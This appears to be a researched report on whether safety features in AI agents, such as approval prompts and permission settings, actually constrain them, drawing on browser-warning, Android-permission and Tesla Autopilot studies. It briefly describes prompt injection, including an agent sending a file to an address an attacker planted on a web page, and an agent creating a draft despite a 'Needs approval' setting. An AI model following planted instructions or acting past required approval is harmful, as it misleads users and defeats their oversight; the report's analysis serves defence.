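# Do reassuring safety features in AI agents actually limit what the agents do?

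## Feeling safe and being protected: the question and how to measure it

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task by taking actions, such as running commands, sending messages or buying things. A user might ask one to arrange a visit to a relative by finding the dates in an e-mail thread, buying a train ticket, putting the trip in the calendar and writing back to confirm. The user would see several safety features. A settings page lists what the agent may do with the mailbox. Before the agent pays or sends the message, a box appears with the details and buttons to allow or deny the action. Small print warns that the agent can make mistakes, and afterwards a log shows each step it took.

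Such features are common. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) examined 21 agent products as of April 2026 and found that 15 ask for approval while the agent works, 16 let users set boundaries such as permitted folders, and 14 let users write rules for the agent. Companies want these features to keep the agent from doing harm and to make people comfortable enough to hand over work. A feature can reassure people without protecting them, and an approval box looks much the same whether or not it protects the user.

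The harm can come from the agent itself when it overreaches, which means doing more than the user asked for, such as deleting the e-mail thread after booking the trip. It can also come from an outsider who uses prompt injection, which means planting text in material the agent reads to redirect the agent.

### Assurance and constraint

In *The Difference Between Feeling and Reality in Security*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2008) argued that the word "security" covers both a feeling and a reality, and that people can have either one without the other. A seller can try to make customers feel more secure by protecting them better and hoping they notice, or by leaving the protection unchanged and hoping they don't. Schneier argued that feeling and reality tend to converge when people see enough good and bad outcomes to judge by and emotion doesn't cloud their judgment. People can judge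 burglar alarms this way because they can watch the crime rate. It is much harder with defences against very rare attacks, because if no attack came before or after the defence was introduced, nobody can tell whether it worked. Most users of AI agents have a similar problem, since someone who has approved several hundred actions without a disaster has learned little about whether the approval box would have prevented one.

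This report uses "assurance" for anything in a product that makes its user feel that the agent is safe or under control, and "constraint" for anything that prevents, stops or reverses actions the agent should not take. A permission prompt, which lets the user allow or deny one action before the agent takes it, provides assurance just by appearing, but it provides constraint only if the user reads it, understands it and is prepared to say no.

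Assurance and constraint can vary independently, which gives four combinations.

| | Weak constraint | Strong constraint |
|---|---|---|
| High assurance | Written rules that only the agent's own compliance upholds | A folder restriction that the user sets and software checks at every file access |
| Low assurance | A mode that runs every action with no prompt and no reviewer | A block on network access that the user never hears about |

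The folder restriction is an enforced limit because software outside the agent applies it, whatever the agent decides. Wang and colleagues point out that a rule allowing the agent to read one project folder needs no interpretation, so a program can check each access against it. Plain-language instructions can feel just as secure to the user who writes them. Claude Code and Cursor, two coding agents, both read a file of such instructions. But a prompt injection may have misled the model that interprets them, and Wang and colleagues think relying on them is no better than asking the agent to promise to behave.

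Labels on a settings page can also suggest more control than the product gives. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, examined five commercial agents in May and June 2026. The Claude chatbot offered three settings for each permission: "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked". With "Needs approval" selected, Claude created an e-mail draft without asking, and the browser's console showed that the software had marked the action as requiring no approval. Michael and Roesner attribute this to an AI reviewer that sometimes decides in the user's place, and they found no way to switch it off except by revoking access to the tool. An unsent draft does little damage, but a user who had read the label would reasonably believe that every action waits for their approval. The extreme case would be a placebo control, a setting that does nothing.

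Strong constraint with little assurance is probably safer than the reverse, but it still causes problems. A company may run its agent in a sandbox, an enforced limit that confines the agent to chosen files, programs or network addresses, and never tell users. Wang and colleagues observe that when safeguards work out of sight, users cannot perceive them, adjust their trust to them or work out why a legitimate action failed. These users may refuse to delegate at all, or may closely supervise steps that carry no risk.

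When assurance and constraint are both low, users at least have an accurate sense of how little protection they have. The coding agent Aider comes with no sandbox. Claude Code has a mode nicknamed YOLO that, according to Michael and Roesner, lacks even an automatic reviewer, so a developer who turns it on has little reason to feel protected.

### Trust calibration

Research on older kinds of automation offers a way to describe how well people's sense of safety matches their actual protection. In *Trust in automation* (2004), Lee and See define trust as an attitude, roughly the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is a behaviour, and it doesn't always follow trust. An operator may trust a system but not have time to switch it on, or doubt it but use it anyway because they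 lack confidence in their own skill.

Trust calibration is the degree to which a person's trust in a system matches how reliable the system is. Lee and See plot trust against the system's capability, with calibrated trust on the diagonal. Overtrust lies above the diagonal and leads people to use automation where they should not. Lee and See cite the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose crew did not intervene when its navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Distrust lies below the diagonal, as in paper mills where operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit. With AI agents, overreliance means accepting an output or action that the person should have rejected, and unwarranted distrust means rejecting or rechecking work that the agent does well.

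It is not enough for trust to match capability on average. Lee and See also ask how precisely trust follows differences in capability (resolution) and whether people trust particular functions at particular moments or the system as a whole (specificity). An agent may edit documents well and handle payments badly, so a user with a single overall impression of it will misjudge at least one of those abilities.

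Trust also depends on things that have no bearing on capability. Lee and See review studies in which cool colours and a balanced layout raised trust in an interface, a formal photograph of the author made a research article seem more trustworthy, and pilots followed a system's advice more blindly when it came with detailed pictures. They advise designers to "Design for appropriate trust not greater trust." With agents, a user forms one opinion of the agent and another of the safety features around it. Someone who distrusts the agent entirely may still give it access to their mailbox because they trust the approval box too much.

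### Why people miss what they are supposed to catch

Automation bias is the tendency to let an automated aid replace one's own checking. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students performed simulated flight tasks, half of them with a monitoring aid that announced events and recommended responses. The aid failed to announce 6 of 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Skitka calls these misses omission errors. Students with the aid also made commission errors, following an average of 3.92 of the six recommendations that the gauges or the map contradicted, although they knew that the instruments were always right and the aid could be wrong.

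The aid still helped, since students who had it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, against 84 for the others. But they relied on it too much even though they were fairly sceptical of it, estimating that it announced about 81 per cent of events when it actually announced 94 per cent. This makes over-reliance harder to measure with a questionnaire.

Habituation is a decline in response to a repeated stimulus. Thompson and Spencer listed its characteristics in a 1966 paper, and Florida State University's *Characteristics of Habituation* reproduces the list. The response recovers if the stimulus stops for a time. It declines faster when the stimulus is frequent or weak, and the decline carries over to other stimuli. Permission prompts are often frequent, mild and alike, so they are good candidates for habituation. Approval fatigue is the corresponding decline in attention as a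 person answers many similar prompts.

In *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), Vance, Jenkins and colleagues studied how people get used to security warnings in everyday phone use. For three weeks, 102 students downloaded apps to their own phones and were told to refuse any app that requested one of four risky permissions, such as permission to delete their photos. At first they refused 87 per cent of the risky apps. By the end, students who always saw the same style of warning refused 55 per cent, while those whose warnings changed in appearance refused 76 per cent.

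The low-prevalence effect is the tendency to miss targets more often when they are rare. *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) demonstrated it with searches modelled on problems such as finding knives in luggage. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reports that rarity alone can raise miss rates from 10 per cent to 30 or 40 per cent. This happens mainly because people become readier to answer "nothing there", which also lowers their false alarms, rather than because they see less well. In a baggage-screening phone game, players found 92 per cent of the items that appeared more than 1 per cent of the time, but only 27 per cent of those that appeared less than 0.15 per cent of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*.

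Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) note in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* that making people wait before they answer does not remove the low-prevalence effect. Scattering known targets through the task helps, but mainly with targets that resemble the planted ones.

It is uncertain how far these findings carry over from looking at pictures to judging an agent's commands. Caruso and colleagues describe some tasks, including one on spotting road hazards, in which the effect appeared only when people learned after each answer whether they had been right. Users of agents seldom get such explicit feedback, though a long run of approvals after which nothing breaks may work similarly.

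### Counting what gets through

Suppose an agent proposes N actions, of which a share d is dangerous. Let c be the catch rate, the share of dangerous actions that a person or mechanism stops. The number of dangerous actions that go through is

N × d × (1 − c)

Protection also interferes with harmless work. The person or mechanism stops N × (1 − d) × f harmless actions, where f is the false alarm rate, the share of harmless actions that are stopped. The user's burden is the number of interruptions multiplied by the time each one takes.

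The approval rate is the easiest figure to collect, but it is a poor measure of protection, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an agent issues 1,000 permission prompts, and 5 of the actions are dangerous. A perfectly careful user denies those 5 and approves the rest, for an approval rate of 99.5 per cent. A careless user who always clicks "allow" approves 100 per cent. A third user denies five harmless actions by mistake and allows all five dangerous ones, so the approval rate is again 99.5 per cent, but the catch rate is zero. An approval rate close to 100 per cent therefore cannot by itself show whether a user is paying attention. If reading each prompt properly takes ten seconds, it also takes the careful user close to three hours to stop five actions.

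To measure the catch rate, someone has to know which actions are dangerous, and the practical way to know is to plant some. Becker and colleagues describe airport screening software that projects fictitious weapons into X-ray images of travellers' bags and tells the screeners when they have spotted one. The proportion of planted cases matters. If people miss more dangerous actions when those actions are rare, they will probably catch a smaller share in daily use than in a test where half the actions are dangerous.

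So c can vary even for the same person and the same prompt. It can fall as N grows, through habituation, and as d shrinks, through the low-prevalence effect. A safer agent could therefore, in theory, let more harm through. Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 actions (the numbers are again invented), of which 50 are dangerous, and the user catches 80 per cent of those. Then 10 get past. If the number of dangerous actions halves to 25, but the user relaxes and the catch rate falls to 50 per cent, 12 or 13 get past. The formula also gives every dangerous action the same weight, whether the agent overwrites a draft or a company's database, so a count of failures means little unless we also know how bad each was and whether anyone could undo it.

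How safe people feel needs to be measured separately from how well they are protected. Researchers usually ask people how safe or in control they feel, or how often they think the system errs, and compare the answers with what the system did. The results from Skitka's students are a reason to record what people do as well.

### Competing claims about ease of use

Wang and colleagues argue that mechanisms with stronger guarantees of constraining an agent also take more effort to use, and that this effort wears users out.

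Others reply that the trade-off is avoidable if the limit does not depend on the user's attention. Michael and Roesner call for enforcement that relies less on the user, and think reliable enforcement is technically possible with little user effort.

A more pessimistic claim is that reassuring people weakens the limits on what agents do, because people who feel safe stop watching. Lee and See suggest that, with automation in general, greater trust leads to less vigilant monitoring, which in turn leads to greater trust.

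## Browser warnings and app permissions: what happened when users were asked to decide

Web browsers and smartphones left security decisions to ordinary users long before AI agents did. Phone users saw a list of what a new app requested access to and chose whether to install it. Browser users saw a warning before a suspicious website loaded and chose whether to continue. Studies of the two reached rather different conclusions about how much attention people pay.

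### Permission lists that few people read

In the early 2010s, an Android app needed permissions to do things like read the phone's contacts or send text messages. Android 2.2 had 134 of these permissions. The developer declared which ones the app needed, and just before installation the user saw the list and could either accept all of it or cancel. Android enforced the permissions, so an app without the text-message permission could not send texts, but the user had to decide whether the list was acceptable.

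*Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha and colleagues, 2012) investigated whether people noticed and understood these lists. The researchers surveyed 308 Android users online and interviewed another 25 in person, watching them install apps on their own phones. In the survey, 17.5 per cent said they had looked at the permissions the last time they installed an app. The proportion was nearly the same among 24 people observed, of whom 4 looked at the list, 10 didn't look but knew it was there, and 10 didn't know it existed. Three of those who knew about it volunteered that they used to read the lists and had stopped. Habituation is a likely reason, since about 90 per cent of apps came with such a list.

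Understanding was worse. Of the 302 survey respondents who answered three multiple-choice questions about what particular permissions allow, only 8 got all three right. An answer counted as right only if it included every correct option and no wrong one, and about half of all answers included at least one correct option. This strict marking doesn't seem to have hidden much knowledge, though, because people also did poorly in interviews. Only 9 of 25 people correctly said whether an app they had recently used could send text messages without their knowledge, which is no better than guessing. Four people had chosen apps that could send texts, and three of them said the app could not.

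Other people overestimated what they were granting. Android listed the permission to make phone calls under the heading "Services that cost you money", and almost as many respondents thought it let apps charge their credit card as understood that it let them make calls. Felt and colleagues point out that someone who believes every app gets dangerous powers has little reason to read the permission list for any particular app.

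The study also gives reason to doubt self-reports. In the survey, 57 per cent said they had decided against an app because of its permissions. When interviewers asked for details, only 5 of 25 people could give them, and two of those five understood very little of the permissions on their own phones. Only 2 of the 25 paid attention to permissions, understood them reasonably well and had acted on them. The study did not test whether users would detect a malicious app, so it has no detection rate, but the rate was probably low for most users. Felt and colleagues were more hopeful about the 5 of 25 who were aware of permissions and fairly well informed about them, because these people might protect others by complaining in app reviews, which 22 of the 25 read before installing an app.

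People can also respond to a dialog because it looks familiar, without considering what it asks. In *Trained to accept?*, Böhme and Köpsell (2010) showed 12 variations of a consent dialog to 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. Users were less likely to consent when the dialog asked politely or when its buttons made clear that the choice was voluntary. They were more likely to consent the more the dialog resembled a software licence agreement. Böhme and Köpsell think politeness slightly encouraged consent, as social psychology would predict, but habit had a stronger effect. In their view, users had so often been required to accept a dialog before they could continue that they blindly accepted others that looked the same.

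The link to licence agreements is the researchers' presumption. Still, users of a privacy tool are not obviously careless, and the finding complicates the usual advice about ease of use. A consistent, familiar layout usually makes software easier to use, but in a consent dialog it may also prompt people to agree out of habit.

### Warnings that people heeded

Results like these encouraged security specialists to believe that users will click through any warning. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) tested that belief on 25.4 million warnings shown during ordinary browsing in Chrome and Firefox. The data came from users who had agreed to share usage statistics with the browser's maker.

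Malware warnings appear when a site is on a Google list of sites that spread harmful software, and phishing warnings appear when it is on a list of sites that trick people into giving away information such as passwords. SSL warnings appear when the browser cannot verify that it has a secure connection to the genuine site. Someone may be intercepting the connection, but often the owner has set up the site incorrectly. The table shows the share of warnings after which users continued to the site.

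| Type of warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| SSL | 33.0% (pre-release version) | 70.2% |

In five of the six cases in the table, most users did not click through the warning. At least some Chrome users must have read the warnings, because their behaviour varied with the reason given. Chrome stated the reason for each SSL warning, and users clicked through 82 per cent of those about an untrusted certificate issuer but only 57 per cent of those about an expired certificate. Firefox left the reason off its main warning page, and there the type of error made little difference.

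For malware and phishing, these figures are close to the share of flagged dangerous sites that users avoided, because nearly all of those warnings are correct. Firefox users turned back from more than 90 per cent of these sites, and Chrome users from about 80 per cent. The share of all dangerous sites avoided must be lower, because sites missing from Google's list produce no warning. The SSL figures can't be read this way, because many SSL warnings are false alarms and Akhawe and Felt could not tell which ones.

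The researchers considered several reasons for Chrome's 70 per cent click-through rate. By default, Firefox remembered when a user had accepted a faulty site, while Chrome warned again on every visit. Someone who avoided one faulty site and visited another nine times would therefore have a click-through rate of 50 per cent in Firefox and 90 per cent in Chrome. Chrome also blocked some important sites, including PayPal, when the security check failed. Users could not choose to continue, so the figures excluded these cases, which could explain up to 15 points of the 37-point gap between the browsers.

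Fatigue probably contributed as well. The untrusted-issuer error accounted for more than half of Chrome's SSL warnings, and people clicked through it most often and fastest. They dismissed about half of these warnings within 1.7 seconds, compared with 2.7 seconds for expired certificates. Requiring extra clicks did little to stop people. About 85 per cent of those who reached Firefox's final confirmation box confirmed, and people clicked through Chrome's malware warning at a higher rate than Firefox's, even though Chrome's took two clicks to dismiss and Firefox's took one.

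Users do not ignore all warnings, but they may pay less attention to warnings that are frequent and usually wrong. Chrome's SSL figures fit this pattern well. The browsers also differed in how often they asked users to decide. When a legitimate page contained content from a dangerous site, such as an advertisement, Chrome replaced the whole page with a warning, which people might disbelieve because they trusted the site. Firefox blocked the advertisement and displayed the rest of the page, so users had no decision to make.

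### Safer choices without better understanding

Google then tried to improve Chrome's SSL warning, as described in *Improving SSL Warnings* (Felt, Ainslie and colleagues, 2015). The team's main goal was to help people understand the danger and decide for themselves. If that failed, the team wanted them at least to turn back. It replaced the technical wording with a short statement that attackers might be trying to steal the user's information. It also made the safe choice a bright blue button and hid the link for continuing behind the word "Advanced".

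Google tested new wording for a Chrome warning in both the old layout and a new one, on users of pre-release versions of the browser, with more than 4,000 warnings in each condition. People turned back 30.9 per cent of the time with the original warning, 32.1 per cent with the new wording in the old layout, and 58.3 per cent with the new wording in the new layout. After Google released the redesign to everyone, the figure rose from 37 to 62 per cent. It was still 61 per cent some months later, so novelty can't fully explain the increase.

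The new text hardly improved understanding. In a survey, Felt and colleagues asked what might happen to someone who ignored the warning while checking e-mail. Respondents could answer that a hacker might read the e-mail, which is correct, or that the computer might get malware. With the new text 49 per cent chose correctly, up from 38 per cent with the old, but still no better than guessing. When asked which data were at risk on Facebook or a bank's website, most people wrongly thought that everything was, including the documents on their own computer, and the new text made no significant difference.

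The new warning may make users more cautious without helping them recognise real attacks. Suppose 10 in every 1,000 SSL warnings signal a real attack (the number is invented) and users can't tell which. With the old warning, 31 per cent of users turn back, which stops about 3 attacks and 307 harmless visits. With the new one, 58 per cent turn back, which stops about 6 attacks and 574 harmless visits. The catch rate and the false alarm rate both nearly double because users turn back more often but are no better at recognising danger. This shift is in the opposite direction to the low-prevalence effect.

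Users can tell to some extent when a warning is likely to signal a real attack. Felt and colleagues found that people thought an attack more likely on a banking site than on a film site, which is sensible because banks seldom misconfigure their websites. But people made this distinction with every version of the warning text, so the redesign doesn't explain it. The researchers also couldn't check whether people turned back more often during real attacks.

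Even so, the redesign probably protects people better. A user who turns back needlessly usually misses only one web page, but one who continues over a connection that is under attack may have a password stolen or, in some countries, be imprisoned. The redesign works because Google knew which option was safer and could make it prominent without inconveniencing users much.

The same technique can also work against users. Machuletz and Böhme (2019), in *Multiple Purposes, Multiple Problems*, ran an experiment on cookie consent with 150 university students in two countries. Students who saw a highlighted default button agreed to more uses of their data than the control group did, were less able to recall what they had chosen, and regretted their choice more often. A nudge therefore protects users only as far as its designer's aims match theirs, and companies also have business aims. According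 to *Designing Better Security Warnings*, Mozilla's account of a later Firefox redesign, one such aim was to keep people who saw these warnings from switching to another browser. Mozilla also wanted users to understand the situation and choose safely, and it reports that it met its goals.

### When ignoring a warning makes sense

All of this assumes that people ought to heed warnings. Herley (2009), in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, argued that ignoring security advice is often the rational choice. Everyone who follows a piece of advice pays for it in time and effort, but it benefits only the few who would otherwise have become victims. If the advice reduces a person's yearly chance of becoming a victim by Δp, and a victim suffers harm H, then following it makes sense only when

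cost of following the advice < Δp × H

Herley applied this to the advice that people should inspect web addresses to avoid phishing. He estimated that phishing caught 0.37 per cent of users a year and assumed that each victim spent 10 hours recovering, which averages 2.2 minutes per user per year. Inspecting addresses for one minute a day would take 365 minutes a year, about 164 times as much time as it would save even if it prevented every case. Herley counted mainly time because banks usually refunded the stolen money.

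Herley was harsher still about certificate warnings, which include the SSL warnings above. Phishing sites at the time hardly ever used certificates, so they did not set off these warnings. He knew of no evidence that one had ever saved a user from harm, and concluded that practically all were false alarms. He still thought some security advice was worthwhile, but wanted the people who give it to find out how often each attack happens, withdraw outdated advice and take users' time into account.

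One reply is that averages don't show who gets hurt. Felt and colleagues cite SSL warnings that appeared during real attacks, including an alleged attack by Syria's telecommunications ministry on Facebook users and attacks on users of Google and GitHub in China. For a dissident, H could be imprisonment, which an estimate based on ten hours of cleanup doesn't capture. A browser can't easily tell which users are dissidents, so it has to warn everyone.

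Warnings can also take much less time than the precaution in Herley's example. Most Chrome users saw at most one SSL warning a month. At five seconds each, that is at most a minute a year, less than the 2.2 minutes that the average user loses to phishing by Herley's figures. This leaves out the inconvenience of giving up the page, but it suggests that a rare warning at the right moment can be worth the trouble when a daily precaution is not.

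The click-through figures partly support Herley's argument. People mostly obeyed the malware and phishing warnings, which were nearly always right, and were more likely to dismiss SSL warnings, which were often wrong. But the result of the redesign experiment is hard to explain by people weighing costs and benefits. Changing the layout but not the words nearly doubled the share of people who turned back, although the danger was no greater and continuing took only one more click. Many people seem to have clicked the most prominent button.

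### Asking at the moment of use

Google originally showed Android's permission list before installation because it feared that frequent prompts would teach people to press "OK" automatically. As the 2012 study found, people dismissed the list anyway, and it appeared before they could see why the app needed each permission. In 2015, Android M switched to run-time permissions, which iPhones already had. Users now saw a prompt the first time an app tried to use something sensitive, such as their location or photos. They could connect the request to what they were doing, and since the prompt appeared only once, there were few prompts to get tired of.

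In *Android Permissions Remystified*, Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues (2015) examined whether asking users once is enough. They modified phones running an older version of Android to record every time an app used a permission, and 36 people used them as their main phones for a week. The phones recorded 27 million uses, more than 100,000 per person per day. Three quarters happened when the user had no sign that the app was running, and 60 per cent when the screen was off.

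Android showed an icon when an app was using GPS, but apps could also get the phone's location from nearby Wi-Fi networks, phone masts or a stored earlier reading. The icon appeared for only 0.04 per cent of location requests, so anyone who relied on it would have greatly underestimated how often apps checked their location.

At the end of the week, Wijesekera and colleagues showed participants screenshots taken when an app had requested something sensitive, whether or not they were using that app at the time. Participants said they would have blocked 35 per cent of the 423 requests, and 30 of the 36 people wanted to block at least one. For about half of the unwanted requests, they objected that the app didn't need the data for what it was doing. One participant saw no reason for an app to use their location at that moment, while another was happy for a weather app to have it because the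 forecast depended on it.

This is why a single decision on first use is not enough. A user may reasonably allow an app to read their location while they are looking at a map, but the same permission lets the app read it at night with the screen off. But asking every time would be impractical. Even if the phone asked only about location, text messages and browsing history, and only when an app obtained the data, each user would face 5,111 prompts a day, or one every 17 seconds around the clock. Wijesekera and colleagues therefore proposed software that would predict which requests a user would object to and ask only about those.

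The study is limited evidence about Android's change because it recorded apps on the older system and did not compare the two kinds of prompt. Participants also gave their answers afterwards, when refusing had no consequences, whereas a real refusal might have stopped part of the app from working. But the logs alone show the gap between what a person approves once and what an app then does repeatedly.

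### What carries over to agents

Choosing "always allow" for a kind of action gives an AI agent the same sort of permission that an Android app gets on first use. Someone who chooses it while a coding agent is deleting temporary files may also have allowed the agent to delete files elsewhere an hour later. An agent that instead asks before every command can produce more prompts in an afternoon than a browser produces SSL warnings in a year. Fatigue should therefore be a bigger problem with agents, but browser data can't show how many dangerous actions people approve.

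Herley's inequality gives a rough idea of when a prompt is worth reading. Suppose a bad action would take 10 hours to repair, and a careful reader would always catch it in ten seconds. If 1 action in 1,000 is bad, reading each prompt avoids an average of 36 seconds of repair work, so it is worth the ten seconds. If only 1 in 10,000 is bad, reading avoids just 3.6 seconds, and a user saves time on average by clicking "allow" without looking. The answer changes for an action that nobody can repair, such as publishing a customer's records, so it makes little sense to give it the same prompt as a routine one.

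The success of malware warnings may not carry over to AI agents. Browsers show those warnings only when a site is on a list of known dangers, so each one is informative. Many agent prompts appear because an action belongs to a general category, such as running a command or sending a message, whether or not anything is suspicious. In that respect they are closer to Android's install-time permission lists. The redesigned SSL warning is also hard to copy. A browser can steer all users away from a site because another will often do, but a user who denies an agent's action interrupts work they asked for.

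To judge an agent's request, a user may need to know what happened several steps earlier, which is mostly not a problem with browser warnings. Judging an SSL warning requires knowing about the current site and connection. Suppose an agent asks to send a spreadsheet to an accountant. The recipient's name looks right and the file is correct, so the user approves. But the agent took the address from a web page it had read ten minutes earlier, where an attacker had planted it. Unless the prompt showed where the address came from, the user could read all of it and still have no reason to refuse.

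## Tesla's Autopilot and the check on driver attention

Tesla's Autopilot steers, accelerates and brakes without asking the driver to approve anything. The driver is supposed to watch the road the whole time and take over if the car makes a mistake. This supervision is the main safeguard for a consumer AI product that Tesla has sold in about two million cars in the United States. The situations Autopilot can't handle are fairly rare, so supervising it is somewhat like searching luggage for knives, which people often miss when they seldom see them.

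### What the driver has to do

Autopilot combines Traffic-Aware Cruise Control, which maintains the car's speed and its distance from the vehicle in front, with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. Engineers call this partial or Level 2 automation, meaning the driver remains responsible for supervising it. *About Autopilot*, a page of Tesla's owner's manual, tells drivers to keep their hands on the wheel, pay attention to the road and be ready to act immediately.

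For years, Autopilot checked that drivers had their hands on the steering wheel by measuring torque, the slight turning force that a hand applies to it. If the sensor registered none for a while, Autopilot flashed a light and displayed a message asking the driver to apply some. If the driver didn't respond, it flashed the light faster and sounded a chime. As a last resort, it slowed the car to a stop and locked the driver out of Autosteer for the rest of the trip. According to Tesla's *Autosteer*, another manual page, using a turn signal, or a button or scroll wheel on the steering wheel, also counts as having hands on the wheel.

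A driver can do any of these things while looking at a phone. One man's Tesla was in a rear-end collision while he was on his way to work in Los Angeles. He told the NTSB, the federal board that investigates transport accidents, that he had been drinking coffee and eating a bagel, and that his hand had stayed in contact with the wheel while resting on his knee. In a fatal crash in Mountain View, California, in 2018, the driver was probably distracted by a game on his phone. The board found that Tesla's ineffective monitoring had contributed to his complacency, according to The Nation Thailand's *Deadly Tesla crash tied to technology and human failures, NTSB says*.

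### What the crash investigators found

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car safety regulator, began investigating Autopilot after Teslas hit emergency vehicles. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) describes its review of 956 crashes up to August 2023 in which Autopilot was allegedly in use. NHTSA excluded 377 of them because another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was not fully engaged or had nothing to do with the crash, or the evidence was inconclusive.

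The largest remaining group was 211 crashes in which the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path. These crashes killed 14 people and injured 49. For 109 of them, NHTSA could estimate how long an attentive driver would have been able to see the hazard. The driver would have had at least five seconds in 59 crashes, and at least ten seconds in 19 of those. At 70 miles an hour, a car covers about 500 feet in five seconds. In 82 per cent of the 135 incidents where NHTSA could trace the driver's reaction, the driver braked less than a second before the impact or not at all.

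These drivers had satisfied Tesla's check on their attention. NHTSA concluded that Autopilot's warnings did not do enough to keep drivers engaged, and called Tesla an industry outlier for combining a weak check with a system that drivers could use so freely. In its closing summary, NHTSA described a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do. It thought the name contributed to this gap, because "Autopilot" suggests that the driver isn't in control. Other carmakers mostly used words like "assist".

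Autopilot also discouraged drivers from helping with the steering. It resisted when they turned the wheel, and switched Autosteer off if they turned it hard enough, whereas the other systems NHTSA tested let the driver steer and then resumed. This may affect drivers' habits. *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024), from the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), reports that drivers used to systems that switch off in this way are less willing to steer or put their hands on the wheel in difficult situations.

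A driver could also cancel Autosteer without noticing, because the cruise control stayed on. NHTSA identified 55 crashes in which this seems to have happened. In 43 of them, the car crashed less than five seconds after it stopped steering itself. Drivers therefore had to apply enough force to the wheel for the sensor to detect, but not so much that they switched off Autosteer.

Crash files can't show what share of Autopilot's mistakes drivers correct, because a driver who brakes in time leaves no crash to investigate. Drivers do correct some of them. According to IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving*, many regular users of Autopilot and two similar systems said they had suddenly had to take over when the automation did something unexpected.

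### Drivers learn the timing

In *Finding windows of opportunity*, Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024) studied how drivers respond to the attention check as they get used to it. They lent a 2020 Tesla Model 3 to 14 people who had never used partial automation and filmed them driving it for a month. The cars had a camera facing the driver, but Autopilot did not yet use it to check attention. The volunteers drove 12,161 miles with Autopilot on and received 3,858 reminders.

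Between the first week and the fourth, drivers became less attentive even though the rate of reminders that escalated to louder warnings fell by 64 per cent. The rate of initial reminders rose by 26 per cent, and in the seconds before, during and after these reminders, the share of time with no hands on the wheel increased by 33 percentage points. Drivers also looked away from the road more and did more things unrelated to driving. They had learned how long they could ignore the road before the warnings became unpleasant, and they responded just before then.

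The sensor made mistakes in both directions. In about half of the cases with usable video, drivers had at least one hand on the wheel when they received an initial reminder, presumably because they weren't moving it enough. Drivers also sometimes stopped a reminder by nudging the wheel with a knee. The study recorded 16 lockouts. They became less common from week to week, but one driver accounted for 12 of them, so the decline is weak evidence that lockouts change behaviour. The study also had only 14 participants, 12 of them men, and analysed their behaviour only around the time of a reminder.

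A study of 29 people driving Volvos suggests that the problem isn't specific to Tesla. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) reports that people ate, groomed themselves and used electronic devices more often with Volvo's partial automation than without it. Two groups became more distracted during the second half of the month. A third group, which drove after Volvo had updated the attention reminders, did not become more distracted, but its drivers were distracted more than 30 per cent of the time from the start. The researchers had also recruited this group differently, so they could not tell whether the update had any effect.

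Reminders seem to reassure people. Electronic Design's *Study Finds Drivers Treat Partially Automated Vehicles as Self-Driving* reports that, in the survey of regular users, the vast majority of those who had received reminders found them helpful and said they felt safer because of them. They may have been partly right, since a reminder can bring a distracted driver's attention back to the road. But the drivers in the Tesla study received more reminders as they became less attentive, so feeling safer because of them could be a mistake.

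### The recall

In December 2023, Tesla recalled all its cars with Autopilot in the United States, acknowledging that the system's controls might not be enough to prevent misuse. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) lists the changes. Tesla made the warnings larger and moved them higher on the screen in two models. It monitored drivers more closely just after they switched Autopilot on, and made its attention checks stricter near traffic lights and stop signs off the highway. Drivers whom Autopilot had repeatedly locked out lost access for a week.

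Tesla also added a setting that made the cruise control switch off together with Autosteer, so that drivers would notice they had to steer. But in recalled cars the setting was off by default, so drivers had to find it in a menu. They could also switch it off again, even while driving. The drivers who most needed the change probably didn't realise there was a problem.

NHTSA opened an inquiry into the recall in April 2024. It had already found 20 crashes among cars with the new software, including nine in which the car hit something in its path. When NHTSA's engineers covered the cabin camera, they could not find any difference in when the old and new software began warning the driver. Phil Koopman, who studies the safety of automated driving at Carnegie Mellon University, thought Tesla had tried to get away with the smallest possible fix, according to Transport Topics' *NHTSA Seeks Information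 From Tesla on Autopilot Fix*.

The 20 crashes show that the recall did not eliminate the problem. Determining whether it reduced the problem would require comparing crashes per mile before and after the update, and NHTSA asked Tesla for the mileage. Slow installation probably does not explain any continuing problem, because 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 recalled cars (nearly 99 per cent) had the update by January 2026, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026).

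### The name, and what replaced Autopilot

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) accepted a judge's conclusion that Tesla's marketing terms "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" were misleading, according to its *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025). Tesla's website had also described a system designed to make trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". The DMV gave Tesla 60 days to deal with the name "Autopilot" or lose its licence to sell cars in the state for 30 days. Tesla stopped using the name in its California marketing and avoided the suspension, according to the DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026). It had already renamed its more advanced system "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". Tesla also sued to reverse the decision and regain the right to use the old names, according to the Los Angeles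 Times' *Tesla pushes back against California's regulators* (2026).

In October 2026, a federal appeals court threw out an order that had allowed California customers to bring class action claims over Tesla's self-driving marketing (Claims Journal, *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims*, 2026). The order concerned whether customers could sue as a group, not whether the marketing misled them.

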